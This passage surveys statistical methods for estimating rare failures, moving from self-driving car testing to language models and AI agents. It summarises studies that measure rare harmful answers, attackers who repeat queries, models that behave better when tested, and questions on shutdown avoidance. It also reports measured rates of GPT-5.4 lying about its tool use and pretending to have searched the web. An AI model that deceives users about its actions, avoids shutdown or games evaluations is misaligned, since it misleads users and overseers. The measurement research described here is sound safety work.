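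Disengagements that cluster in certain months could explain the extra variation, but so could changes in the fleet or its routes. The correction widens the interval but doesn't identify the cause. The best estimate is that Waymo's rate fell 38% over the two years, but the data are compatible with anything from a 70% fall to a 27% rise, so the result doesn't show that the rate stayed the same either. Pan and colleagues conclude that Waymo should keep monitoring and not report progress.

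Cruise and Pony AI reduced their disengagements per mile, but that alone doesn't show that their cars became safer. Zhao and colleagues point out that a nervous safety driver may take over when the car was driving safely, and that both car and driver may miss a danger that happens to pass without harm. As the software improves, drivers may also trust it more and watch the road less closely. Disengagements would then fall partly because drivers were supervising less well. A company judged by its disengagement rate also has a reason to discourage its drivers from intervening.

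Trends are still useful for planning. Zhao and colleagues had earlier fitted reliability growth models, which extrapolate the falling failure rate of software under repair, to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements. They found the forecasts helpful for deciding how much more testing to do, but they advise against using them to decide whether a car is safe. A falling trend does not mean every update was an improvement, and the assessor needs to know about the latest update, which has the least data.

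### Miles driven before an update

Companies change their software throughout testing, so much of a fleet's mileage was driven on versions that have since been replaced. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) notes that a company would also have to redesign its car after a fatal failure, which could make the earlier data obsolete just when they had become informative.

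In the 2020 paper, the assessor states a probability that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. This is a compromise between discarding all the old miles, which would waste evidence if the update was small, and counting them all, which would assume that the update did no harm.

Suppose the old version drove 69 million miles without a death, enough for 95% confidence in the human rate with a 90% prior. The new version then needs the following mileage to earn the same confidence:

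| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

With 1% doubt that the new version is no worse than the old one, it needs more than a quarter of the miles in the original test. With 20% doubt, it needs far more miles than the old version did. The old evidence seems worse than useless here because it supports the new version only through the claim that the new version is probably no worse. The assessment of the old version, by contrast, started with 90% confidence that it met a very strict goal. An assessor who could justify that 90% for the new version directly would need only 69 million miles and could ignore the old record.

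Failure-free driving with the old version at first raises confidence in the new version, but eventually lowers it. In the worst case, the old version was nearly perfect and the update broke it. A longer clean record makes it more plausible that the old version was nearly perfect, but provides no evidence against the update having broken it.

The same calculation applies when a company takes unchanged software to a new city. The assessor then needs to estimate the probability that the new roads are no more dangerous for the car than the old ones.

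An operator can gather the missing miles while limiting the possible harm by releasing vehicles in stages, starting with a small fleet. Bishop and colleagues proposed this approach, as Salako and Muhammad describe. At each stage, the operator uses the failure-free record so far to make a conservative estimate of the risk over a limited period ahead, and adds cars only as that estimate improves. A small fleet may still not experience a power cut before the operator expands it.

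## Language-model behaviours too rare to appear in testing

If a language model gives no harmful answer in 1,000 test requests, the developer can rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%, by the same arithmetic as for failure-free miles. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a behaviour that occurs once in a million messages would occur about 2,500 times a day, but a test of 1,000 messages would have only a 0.1% chance of revealing it.

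Language models are easier to study than cars in one respect, because a developer can put the same request to a model thousands of times, and can also calculate how likely the model is to give a particular answer, even one it never gives during the test.

### One question, ten thousand answers

Most safety tests collect one or a few answers to each question. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) collected 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public set of questions that a model should refuse. They had another model judge the answers. For comparison, they also collected the single answer that each model gives when it always picks the most likely next word.

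| Model | Questions with a harmful answer, one answer each | Questions with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The two models that tied at 1.6% ended up ten percentage points apart, so a test with single answers can miss real differences between models.

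With so many answers, even rare mistakes by the judge matter. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of the questions would appear to produce a harmful answer. The judge probably made fewer false alarms than that, at least on Olmo-3-7B, where a rate of one in 50,000 would be enough to account for the whole 17.9%.

### Extending the trend to more queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces a given behaviour. This is f(x) in the formula for failure probability, applied to one kind of failure. Most queries have tiny elicitation probabilities and a few have much larger ones. The highest in a sample of 100,000 queries will usually exceed the highest in a sample of 1,000, and the researchers wanted to forecast by how much.

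They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, allows three shapes for the far tail of most distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, this shape means that for high scores

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

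where a is negative. Setting S to 1/n gives the score that one query in n exceeds, ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a. Converting this score back into a probability gives

−ln pₙ = C · n^(−k)

with k = −1/a and C = e^(b/a). Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore multiplies the logarithm of the worst query's probability by the same factor.

Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75, and the same factor applies at each further step:

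| Queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 million | 1 in 340 |

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Measuring a probability of 10⁻⁸ by sampling answers would take hundreds of millions of them. In most experiments, the researchers therefore chose one harmful sentence in advance and multiplied the probabilities the model assigns to each of its tokens. This gives the exact probability of that sentence, because each token's probability is conditional on the tokens before it. But it covers only one wording, and a model could give the same information in many others.

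### How far off the forecasts were

For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries that asked for instructions. They based their forecasts on a test set of up to 1,000 of these queries and compared them with results for held-out queries. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both from before safety training. The baseline was a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten.

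| Forecast | Average error, Gumbel method | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability in 10,000 to 90,000 queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a high threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one occurrence in 10,000 to 500,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1.7 means the forecast was typically wrong by a factor of about 50. For the highest elicitation probability, 72% of forecasts came within one order of magnitude. If that share and the 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Larger tests made the forecasts more accurate, and with 900 test queries and 90,000 held out, 86% came within one order of magnitude.

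The Gumbel method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, and the bell-curve method underestimated it 72% of the time. A developer would usually prefer a method whose errors tend to be overestimates.

The forecasts for 500,000 queries are a weaker test than they appear, because the researchers built the larger samples by drawing repeatedly from the same 100,000 queries. The forecasts still show how small risks add up. If each of 500,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, it will almost certainly occur at least once.

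Jones and colleagues also tried the method on ordinary system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model. They wrote 100,000 of these and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. On questions where the probability of the undesirable choice never exceeded 50% with any test prompt, the method's forecast of the highest probability of that choice was off by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the bell curve.

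Nobody can check an extrapolation to billions of queries this way. The straight line also describes only the kinds of query that the test contained. Suppose one request in a million is in a rare dialect in which the model doesn't recognise dangerous questions. A test of 1,000 requests will almost certainly contain none of these, so its ten highest scores won't reflect this failure.

### Making the rare event common

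Importance sampling is an alternative to extrapolation that makes the rare behaviour more common in the test and then corrects for the change. The tester draws inputs from a new distribution q instead of the original distribution P. Each input x that produces the behaviour gets a weight of P(x)/q(x), and every other input gets a weight of zero. The average weight over all the runs is an unbiased estimate of the behaviour's probability under P.

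Suppose one in a million ordinary inputs triggers a behaviour, and a tester raises the share of these inputs to one in a hundred. In 10,000 runs they appear about 100 times. Each appearance counts as 0.0001, so the estimated rate is 100 × 0.0001 / 10,000, or one in a million. Ordinary sampling would take about 100 million runs to produce as many.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, introduced this problem for language models and tested several solutions on very small ones, with one, two and four layers. They fed the models random strings of tokens, such as Spanish words or fragments of Python code, and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next one. The true probabilities lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Wu and Hilton measured them by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs,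 while each estimation method was allowed only 65,536 runs. (The rarest outputs would appear about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so even their "true" values are rough.)

Importance sampling works only if the tester can find inputs that trigger the behaviour. If the search finds none, the estimate is zero.

Activation extrapolation can estimate how often a behaviour occurs without any examples of it. A model turns each input into a list of numbers, its activations, and calculates the output from them. One version of the method splits the activations from each ordinary run into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 runs into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the rare output. The pairing assumes the two parts are independent. Wu and Hilton chose parts that are uncorrelated, which is a weaker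 condition, so the estimate can be wrong for the same reason as one that multiplies the probabilities of linked failures as if they were independent.

In Wu and Hilton's tests, importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling. They still expect that searching for inputs that produce a given output will sometimes be hopeless. For example, if a model scrambled its input with a cryptographic hash function, one could estimate the probability of a chosen output by treating the scrambling as random, even though nobody could find an input that produces it.

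Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole answers from four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and from Microsoft's Phi-4. They collected answers from a deliberately unsafe version of each model and weighted each answer by the original model's probability of giving it, divided by the unsafe version's probability. For most questions, 1,000 weighted answers gave about the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary answers from the original model.

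### Eight steps of one in ten

Multilevel splitting estimates the probability of a rare event by dividing the path to it into more likely steps. Suppose an event has a probability of one in 100 million. The tester defines eight levels, each closer to the event and the last being the event itself, so that a tenth of the cases at each level reach the next. Multiplying the eight probabilities gives 0.1⁸, or 10⁻⁸. Each probability is conditional on reaching the previous level, so multiplying them doesn't assume that the steps are independent.

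The tester might start with 1,000 cases, keep the 100 that come closest to the event, and copy them until there are 1,000 again. The tester then varies each copy at random, without letting it fall below the level it has reached. Eight rounds need about 8,000 cases, plus the work of varying them, to reach an event that ordinary sampling would produce on average once in 100 million cases. Errors multiply across the rounds, so if the estimate for each round is 20% too high, the final estimate is 4.3 times the true value.

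Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied splitting to the activations of the same one-, two- and four-layer models. They measured how close a model was to producing the target token by how far that token's score fell below the highest score of any other token. To vary the activations realistically, they fitted a distribution to the activations that ordinary inputs produce. The method sometimes gave estimates that were far too low where the fit was poor, as with strings of hexadecimal characters.

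They also proposed a new way to score estimates. If the true probability is q and the estimate is p, the penalty is

B = ∫ (t − q) / (t + ε)^α dt, from t = q to t = p

which is smallest when p equals q. The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton's measure, which is the case α = 2 and ε = 0, gives an infinite penalty there. The exponent α sets the relative cost of the two kinds of error. With α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low costs about as much as one ten times too high. With α = 2, it costs nearly five times as much.

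The choice of α reversed the ranking. With α = 1.5, splitting beat activation extrapolation on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with it on the two-layer model. With α = 2, which penalises underestimates more heavily, activation extrapolation won because it tends to overestimate. A developer deciding whether a catastrophic behaviour is rare enough might reasonably prefer the method that overestimates.

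Importance sampling did badly in this comparison because its estimates for the rarest outputs were often zero. Wu and Hilton had found it the best method, but they had first adjusted every method's estimates using the known true probabilities, which removed the zeros. That adjustment would be impossible in practice, and it probably explains much of the disagreement.

Liu and colleagues adapted splitting to whole texts in October 2026. Their method pauses the model partway through writing, copies the unfinished texts that seem most likely to end in the rare behaviour, and drops some of the others. Weighting each text keeps the estimate unbiased however the tester chooses which texts to copy.

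They tested the method on a story-writing model with 33 million parameters. For one prompt, a toxic story had a probability of about 1.24 in 100,000, and the best versions of the method averaged 1.25 to 1.29 in 100,000 over 40 repetitions. The reference value comes from about 13 toxic stories in a million, which is too few to confirm such close agreement. Single runs were unreliable, with a standard deviation of about 2 in 100,000, larger than the probability itself. The best version needed about half as many samples as ordinary sampling, while a version that judged unfinished stories only by how toxic they already were needed more than twice as many.

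Liu and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For Llama, they highlight three categories of harmful request, with reference rates between 0.25% and 3.8%. The better version of their method estimated each rate to within 26%, but behaviours that common would usually appear in about a thousand ordinary answers.

### Why a low rate in ordinary use does not limit an attacker

The operational profile describes ordinary users, and an attacker doesn't follow it.

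Repetition alone can make a rare failure likely. If each attempt has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one harmful answer in 10,000 attempts is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or 63%. After 46,000 attempts, it is 99%.

Repeated attempts to get a harmful answer may not be independent. Suppose one query in 10,000 always produces the harmful answer and the rest never do. An attacker who picks a query at random and repeats it 10,000 times would succeed only 0.01% of the time. One who tries a different random query each time would have a 63% chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts, and one who learns which query works needs only one attempt. A query that makes up one in a billion ordinary requests adds at most one in a billion to the probability that an ordinary request fails, even if it works every time.

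Angell and colleagues found that rewording requests, with no intention of attacking the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The queries in Jones and colleagues' experiments asked for dangerous information, but a fixed generator produced them, so the forecasts don't cover real attackers, who learn from their failures.

A model might also behave well whenever it appears to be under test and badly otherwise. Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the probability of catastrophic behaviour over a distribution of inputs broad enough that any input the model could receive in real use has some chance of appearing. Even a tiny probability of catastrophic behaviour would then be a warning. They add that the definition of catastrophe would have to be very strict, so that the model couldn't meet it by accident. Such an estimate could show that dangerous inputs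 exist, but an attacker who found one could use it repeatedly.

### Forecasts checked after release

OpenAI has compared its forecasts of how often GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 would misbehave with the rates it observed after releasing them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) reports the results. To make a forecast, the researchers take recent ChatGPT conversations, remove the last answer from each and have the new model write a replacement. A grading model then counts 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replacements. After release, the same grader counts them in real conversations with the new model.

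These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 answers:

| Behaviour | Previous model, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
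| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The forecast was almost exactly right about the threefold rise in lying about tools, but it was off by a factor of 21 for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web.

Across all three releases, forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Even a rough forecast would score well on this measure, because some behaviours are hundreds of times more common than others. A harder test is to compare the simulation with the assumption that rates will not change. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than this assumption for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but it did no better overall on the statistical score the researchers had registered in advance. It did better for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

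When the rate of a type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's older test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in 7. The simulation's one miss was sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted a decrease but the rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000.

Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were made without knowledge of the outcome. Williams and colleagues registered a set before the model's release in March 2026, but replaced it in April, after improving the simulation and before looking at the observed rates. They later corrected two errors, both in their method's favour. The same grader produced both the forecast and the observed rates, so a behaviour it consistently overlooks would be missing from both, and the forecast would still look accurate.

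Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulation and the real service, not from changes in what users asked. When the researchers removed this source of error, the largest remaining error was a factor of about 2.5. A model asked to tell tests from real use classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the material in traditional evaluations. This reduces the risk that a model behaves better in the simulation because it recognises a test.

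Researchers outside OpenAI can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's private data. OpenAI notes that a behaviour must have a true rate of about 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 100,000 conversations.

A simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations that are likely to go wrong and correcting for this, as in importance sampling, but they have not yet tried it. They add that even this could miss failures caused by a new model's new abilities, because old conversations may never require those abilities.

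## AI agents on long tasks, where one error can lead to another

OpenAI's simulation replaces a single answer in each conversation, but an AI agent may take hundreds of steps to finish one task. Any step can go wrong, so the agent's failure probability per demand depends heavily on the task's length.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. Agents are typically several times faster when they succeed. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it is predicted to succeed 80% of the time.

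### A constant chance of failure per minute

The simplest model comes from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* It assumes that an agent which has not yet failed has the same small chance of failing in every minute of the task's length. Statisticians call this chance the hazard. It is the failure intensity of the self-driving car models, applied to a failure that ends the task. With a constant hazard λ, the chance of completing a task of length t is

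S(t) = e^(−λt)

Setting S to 0.5 gives a 50% horizon of T₅₀ = ln(2)/λ, and setting it to 0.8 gives T₈₀ = ln(1/0.8)/λ. When we divide one by the other, λ cancels:

T₈₀ / T₅₀ = ln(1/0.8) / ln(2) = 0.223 / 0.693 = 0.322

A better agent has a smaller failure rate λ and longer horizons, but the ratio of its 80% horizon to its 50% horizon should always be 0.32. As a rough check, an agent that completes each of three stretches 80% of the time completes all three 0.8³ = 51% of the time, so the 80% horizon must be about a third of the 50% horizon.

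Under this model, the 50% horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive element. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Ord suggests this happens because a long task is a chain of subtasks that must all succeed, and agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

### Comparing the prediction with METR's horizons

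METR's figures for three Anthropic models, released between early 2025 and spring 2026, all give ratios below 0.32:

| Model | 80% horizon | 50% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 minutes | 59 minutes | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (original task suite) | 27 minutes | 4 hours 49 minutes | 0.09 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 hours 6 minutes | at least 16 hours | at most 0.19 |

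Ord had only the first of these and reasonably attributed the gap to noise. But METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, or ratios of about 0.17 to 0.25. Noise would be unlikely to shift the ratios of so many models in the same direction.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates both horizons from a logistic curve fitted to each agent's results on over a hundred software tasks. The ratio therefore depends only on how steeply the curve falls. An agent with a constant hazard might not have a ratio of exactly 0.32, because a constant hazard produces an exponential curve, which has a different shape. A logistic curve with the same midpoint and the same slope there would give 0.37. METR also calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable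 with its current tasks, so the figure for Mythos Preview is weaker evidence than the one for Opus 4.5.

The difference matters most for someone who needs high reliability. Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. With a constant hazard, it would complete 80% of 93-minute tasks, but METR's curve gives 80% only at 27 minutes. For tasks twice as long as the 50% horizon, the constant hazard underestimates success, predicting 25% compared with about 40% on METR's curve.

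At 99% reliability, the constant-hazard model gives a task length of about four minutes, and METR's curve, extended that far, gives about seven seconds. Neither figure is very trustworthy. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### Easy tasks and hard tasks of the same length

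A ratio below 0.32 doesn't prove that the hazard changes during a task. Ord pointed out in a footnote that some tasks may be harder per minute than others.

Suppose an agent's hazard is constant within every task, with a half-life of one hour on the hard half of the tasks and 16 hours on the easy half. Overall, it completes 80% of tasks that are 40 minutes long and 50% of tasks that are about three hours long, so the ratio of the two lengths is 0.22. The success curve falls quickly at first because the agent starts failing on the hard tasks. It then flattens out because the agent already fails most of the hard tasks and still completes most of the easy ones. Varying difficulty, which made separately written programs fail on the same inputs, here makes the success curve fall more gradually.

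METR's repeated runs show that tasks vary a great deal in difficulty. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on each of these tasks, all six runs would succeed or all six would fail on only about 3% of them.

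### A hazard that changes during a task

An agent might also be more likely to fail at some points in a task than at others. It may, for example, make most of its fatal mistakes near the start, when it has to work out what the task requires. The Weibull curve, a standard tool for this, adds one parameter:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the scale. The hazard falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. The predicted ratio becomes 0.322^(1/k), so a k of about 0.48 would give the ratio for Opus 4.5.

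*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, 2026) reports that Weibull fits have given values of k between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Results like these led Ord to withdraw the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026.

Ruiqi Zhao argues convincingly that this conclusion doesn't follow. Whenever the ratio on METR's logistic curve is a quarter or less, exactly the same curve can come from a mixture of tasks with constant hazards or a mixture of tasks with rising hazards. More data of the same kind would not help, because the curve combines what happens within tasks with the differences between them.

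Running the same task twice can help distinguish a hazard that changes during a task from a mix of easy and hard tasks. Suppose the hazard is constant and an agent completes a task with probability p. Its chance of succeeding in both runs is p², the same as its chance of completing a single task that is twice as long and equally hard per minute. This holds for easy and hard tasks alike, so it also holds for any mixture of them. The success rate drops to p² at less than twice the original length if the hazard rises during a task, and at more than twice the length if the hazard falls. For a Weibull hazard with shape parameter k, the multiple is 2^(1/k).

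Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found that no model's 95% interval lay entirely on the side of a falling hazard. For the five leading models in METR's original data, the intervals lay entirely on the side of a rising hazard. That comparison used only pairs of runs from different batches, because runs launched together might share a server fault, which can make a constant hazard look like a rising one.

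The newer data are less clear. Only five leading models had enough runs in different batches, and three of them showed a rising hazard. When Zhao used all pairs of runs but only the tasks that METR had timed people doing, none of the ten leading models showed a rising hazard.

The test also assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that carries on for another hour. METR never observes the same task at two lengths, so nobody can check this with its data. Longer tasks might be harder for an agent from the first minute, in a way that human working time doesn't capture. Zhao suggests cutting the same task off at several points and running each version repeatedly. The evidence so far rules out a single constant hazard for all tasks, but it doesn't establish whether the hazard rises or falls within a task, because nobody has run this experiment on realistic tasks.

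### Models that repeat their own mistakes

A hazard could rise because an agent's earlier errors make later ones more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that requires no planning. They gave a model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total.

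Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts. A model that was right 99% of the time on each turn would have taken about 69 turns to reach that point.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. The decline could have come from the growing length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it. To find out which, they changed the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100.

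Models were less accurate on turn 100 than at the start even when every earlier answer was correct, and their accuracy fell further as the researchers inserted more wrong answers. Sinha and colleagues call the second effect self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue text in the most likely way, and after a string of wrong answers, that may be another wrong answer.

Larger models stayed accurate for more turns. Three with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect on turn 100 when the history was correct, but even they became less accurate when it contained mistakes. Qwen3's "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before answering, were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. The conversation history also left out their earlier reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show whether their training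 or the shorter history made the difference.

Showing a model only its most recent turns helped too, though this works only when the task doesn't depend on earlier turns. Asking models to check their previous answers had mixed results, partly because they made new mistakes while checking.

Self-conditioning begins only after a mistake has ended a perfect run, so it does not explain why perfect runs were so short. It matters for tasks in which an agent can still succeed after some mistakes or can correct them, as a programmer can fix a bug.

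Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of its steps, and it fails a 50-step task if it makes at least two mistakes. If the mistakes are independent, the agent will fail about 9% of tasks. If the first mistake raises the error rate to 5% for the remaining steps, it will fail about 26%. The chance of a run with no mistakes is 60.5% in both cases, so the difference would not show up in a test that counted only perfect runs.

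It is uncertain how much self-conditioning contributes to failures in realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures resembled it, in that the agents repeated the same mistake until they ran out of options. But an agent may repeat a mistake because the task is too hard for it, and only an experiment that changes the agent's history can separate these causes. The effect may well be weaker in current agents, since the models studied date from 2025 and most leading models now reason before they answer.

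### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An average success rate doesn't show how consistently an agent completes the same task, so researchers run each task k times and report two measures. Pass@k is the share of tasks on which at least one run succeeds, and pass^k is the share on which every run does. If a task has success probability p and its runs are independent, at least one run succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, and all k runs succeed with probability p^k.

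Two agents with the same average can have very different results. With five runs, for example:

| Agent | Average success | At least one of five runs | All five runs | Five different tasks in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always completes the same 60% of tasks | 60% | 60% | 60% | 7.8% |
| Has a 60% chance on every task | 60% | 99% | 7.8% | 7.8% |

Pass^k describes only repeats of one task. As the last column shows, a user who sends five unrelated requests has the same 7.8% chance of all five succeeding with either agent. The first agent is still easier to manage, because its operator can learn which tasks not to give it.

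Real agents fall between these extremes. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría, who looked at the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in all four of four runs. On average across models, this four-run horizon was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. With a constant hazard in each task, it would be four times shorter. An agent with a typical ratio and an ordinary horizon of four hours would therefore have a four-run horizon of about 1 hour 40 minutes, instead of the one hour implied by a constant hazard.

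In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They left out τ-bench's other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Where a model allowed it, they turned off deliberate randomness in its choice of words.

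All the models gave inconsistent results, and pass@k was well above pass^k. The models tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. The overall reliability score, which also covers how well agents handle reworded instructions and technical faults, improved moderately over two years on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

Rabanser and colleagues measure an agent's consistency by running each task five times. If a share p̂ of the runs succeed, the task scores (2p̂ − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 with five successes, 0.36 with four and 0.04 with three. Five failures also score 1, so an agent that never completes a task gets a perfect consistency score. This may partly explain why smaller models often scored as well as larger ones, though the researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they have more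 ways to approach a task. With only five runs per task, the score can also overstate consistency. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would score 0.2 on average, even though its true consistency is zero.

Pass@k matters more than pass^k when someone can recognise a failed run and discard it before it takes effect. For example, a programmer whose tests catch every bad attempt can let an agent try five times and keep one that works. Pass^k matters more for an airline whose agent decides refunds, because the agent's first decision takes effect.

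An agent that could detect its own failures could ask for help. Rabanser and colleagues had the agents rate their confidence after each task. On the customer-service tasks, most models' ratings separated successes from failures no better than chance. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did better, and only modestly.

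## Risk models of whole AI systems, and the records they can be checked against

An operator whose agent rarely detects its own failures needs another way to catch them, such as a filter, a monitor or a person who approves each action. Engineers use event trees and fault trees, which are standard tools in nuclear power and aerospace, to estimate how often a failure will get past all of these safeguards.

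### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with a trigger and works forwards. At each barrier it splits into two branches, one where the barrier stops the problem and one where the barrier fails. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its branches.

Suppose an agent attempts a harmful action in 1 of 1,000 tasks, and three barriers each fail 1 time in 10. If the barriers fail independently, harm follows in 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of tasks, or 1 in a million. But if the second barrier fails half the time once the first has failed, and the third fails half the time once the first two have failed, harm follows in 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 of tasks, or 25 in a million. Separate tests of the barriers could show a failure rate of 1 in 10 in both cases, so the analyst needs to know how often each barrier fails after the earlier ones have failed.

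To build a fault tree, an analyst starts with the unwanted outcome and works backwards through its possible causes until each branch ends in an event whose probability someone can estimate. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient.

In the example, harm requires the trigger and the failure of all three barriers, so these meet at an AND gate. Each barrier may have several causes of failure, which meet at an OR gate. Suppose all three barriers depend on the same login service, which is down 1% of the time. To fail 10% of the time in total, each barrier must also fail from faults of its own with probability 1/11. All three then fail together with probability

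0.01 + 0.99 × (1/11)³ = 0.0107

This is almost eleven times the result of multiplying the three 10% figures, which would treat one outage as three separate events. To find such shared causes, analysts often draw a fault tree for each barrier in an event tree. Here, the fault trees imply that the second barrier fails 18% of the time once the first has failed, and the third fails 59% of the time once the first two have.

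### Adapting the method to general-purpose AI

Probabilistic risk assessment uses such trees to estimate how likely and how severe a system's possible accidents are. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) apply it to general-purpose AI in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. The two main obstacles they see are that engineers can't divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and that an AI system may fail in ways nobody put in the tree.

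Their assessors therefore begin with a long checklist of what the system can do, what dangerous subjects it knows about, how it can act on the world, and which parts of society it could affect. For each item, they write scenarios that lead to harm, working forwards and backwards. They then rate each scenario on six levels of severity and nine bands of likelihood, from at least 1 in 10 to less than 1 in a trillion.

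To rate likelihood, the assessors split a scenario into steps:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

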